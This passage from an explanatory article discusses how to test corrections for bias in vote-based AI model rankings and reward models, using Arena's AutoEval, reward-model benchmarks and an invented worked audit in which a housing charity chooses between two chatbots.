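### Checking that a correction worked

A correction for bias needs a test that doesn't share that bias, and more votes from the same platform can't provide one. AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, illustrates the problem.

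AutoEval scores new models before many people have voted on them. It uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes. The new model answers a real prompt that another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability, which counts as a fraction of a vote. Arena then combines these fractional votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual.

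To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The results had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the higher-rated model more than 90% of the time when the gap was over 10 points, and every time when it was over 15. This is good evidence that AutoEval predicts Arena's ranking, but not that the ranking is right. If Arena's voters overrate long answers, AutoEval has to overrate them too to do well on this test.

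*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, an older Arena project by Frick, Li and colleagues, provides a more independent test. It combines 16,038 votes from 6,120 people with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers, such as maths problems and coding tasks. Each of these prompts comes with 32 answers, marked right or wrong. One of the reward models tested, NaiveVerbosityModel, scores answers by length alone. It would have looked respectable in a test based only on votes, because on difficult Arena prompts it predicted 59.8% of them, slightly more than the very large Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 59.3%. On the checkable prompts, however, it averaged 46%, while the other 15 reward models and AI judges averaged between 56% and 69%.

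Frick and colleagues also trained the same small Llama chatbot with nine different reward models and collected 12,190 Arena votes on the results. How well a reward model ranked whole models was almost no help in predicting how popular its chatbot would be. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, had a ranking correlation of 0.95 on difficult prompts but predicted only 56.6% of individual votes correctly, and the chatbot trained with it scored 1,173, compared with 1,178 before training. Errors on individual answers can cancel out when whole models are ranked, but training uses the score of each answer. AutoEval's correlation of 0.98 is therefore weak evidence that its reward model would be good for training.

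A reward model's accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of a chatbot's popularity, ahead of its accuracy on the checkable prompts. That isn't surprising, because the final test was also a vote. Applying style control to that test slightly weakened the link with accuracy on votes but didn't change the link with correctness. All of these correlations are rough because they come from only nine reward models.

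Arena now has a check from outside the votes too. In July 2026, Arena used AI search agents to verify more than 2 million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. It combines the results with the votes in one calculation:

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

Both parts are Bradley–Terry losses, and *w* is 25% by default. The calculation also includes a small penalty that keeps the ratings stable. In the factual part, the winner is the answer whose claims are, on average, more likely to be true. Arena found only a weak positive relationship between models' factuality and their popularity, and most of the top models lost points as *w* increased.

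The factual part averages over claims, so a model can offset one false claim with many obvious truths. It also scores a truthful answer the same as one that makes no checkable claims, so the reward for being informative has to come from the votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) lists the adjustment as an option that readers have to turn on.

The developer should keep any outside test out of training and look separately at cases where the bias favors the right answer and cases where it favors the wrong one, because gains in one group can offset losses in the other in an overall average. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that two existing corrections for length bias often lowered accuracy when the better answer was longer and raised it when the better answer was shorter.

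### A complete audit

In this invented example, a housing charity wants a chatbot that answers tenants' questions and drafts their letters. It has 10,000 comparisons, none of them ties, between two models, Heron and Plover, from a public platform. Heron won 5,700, or 57%, which gives it a lead of 49 rating points.

Before analysing the votes, the charity writes down that its target is legally correct answers to its own mix of requests, which is 80% questions and 20% letters. It will choose the model that gives more correct answers and use the votes only if the two models are nearly equal in correctness.

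The auditor then checks the setup. Heron appeared on the left in 50.2% of comparisons, so position isn't a concern. But in 400 comparisons the site displayed Plover's headings as raw symbols, and Heron won 280 of those. Scripts had also submitted 600 duplicates, of which Heron won 299. The auditor deletes all 1,000 comparisons, whichever model won. Heron won 56.9% of the remaining 9,000, so these faults explain almost none of its lead.

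The mix of prompts matters more:

| Type of prompt | Comparisons | Heron's wins | Share of the charity's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and games | 4,500 | 2,700 (60%) | 0% |
| Letters and other writing | 2,700 | 1,485 (55%) | 20% |
| Practical questions | 1,800 | 936 (52%) | 80% |

Under the charity's mix, Heron wins 0.80 × 52% + 0.20 × 55% = 52.6% of the votes, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. Its lead falls from 49 rating points to 18.

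Next, the auditor checks which kinds of answers win votes. Answers that tell the user to see a solicitor win 36% of the time, and Plover gives that advice four times as often as Heron. The charity's advisers read 50 of these answers and agree with the advice in 41. Part of Heron's lead therefore comes from not telling users to see a solicitor when it should.

Heron also writes longer answers with more formatting. Its lead disappears when those features are held equal. Its win rate is then 48.5%, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, so it is level or slightly behind. Whether the adjusted or unadjusted figure is fairer depends on how useful the extra text is, which the votes don't measure.

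The auditor therefore draws a random sample of 320 questions and 80 letters. Advisers check both answers against the law, with formatting, model names and votes removed. Both answers are correct in 256 of the 400 cases, and neither is correct in 32. Only Heron is correct in 40, and only Plover in 72. Plover is correct 82% of the time and Heron 74%, a difference of 8 points with a margin of error of about 5.

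The sample also shows that the votes don't reliably measure legal accuracy, the charity's target. In the 112 cases where only one answer was correct, users chose it 66 times, or 59%. The margin of error is 9 points, so users may have done no better than chance. Adjusting for style improved the result, but no reweighting could make the votes reliable for this purpose, so the charity shouldn't use them to train a reward model that judges legal advice.

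The charity chooses Plover and then tests its style. It shows 1,200 tenants the same Plover answer as plain paragraphs and as numbered steps, and 58% prefer the steps. It sends 1,000 other tenants one version at random and asks a week later whether they managed to do what the answer advised. Of the 300 in each group who reply, 71% of those sent steps say yes, as do 69% of those sent paragraphs. The margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so the steps may or may not help, but there is no sign that they do harm. The charity adopts the steps and plans to repeat the advisers' check whenever Plover's developer updates the model.

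### What each use requires

The charity's votes were poor evidence about the law, but someone who wanted to predict the next 10,000 votes on the same platform could have used them almost as they were. The evidence a developer needs beyond the votes depends on the use:

| Use | What the votes can contribute | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting votes on the same platform | The outcome itself | Later votes on models that were not in the training data, with regular repeats as users and models change |
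| Choosing a writing style | Likely preferences to test | An experiment that shows intended readers the same content in different styles, and a later check that they could use it |
| Ranking capability | A ranking of what users liked, with and without style control | Tests with checkable answers on the intended tasks, using the exact version and settings on sale |
| Training a reward model | Many examples of choices between real answers | Pairs that differ only in style, accuracy on checkable answers, and tests of the trained chatbot that played no part in its training |
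| Judging safety | Evidence of how users react to refusals and warnings | A written policy, expert judgements on harmful and harmless requests, and tests by people who try to get around the safeguards |
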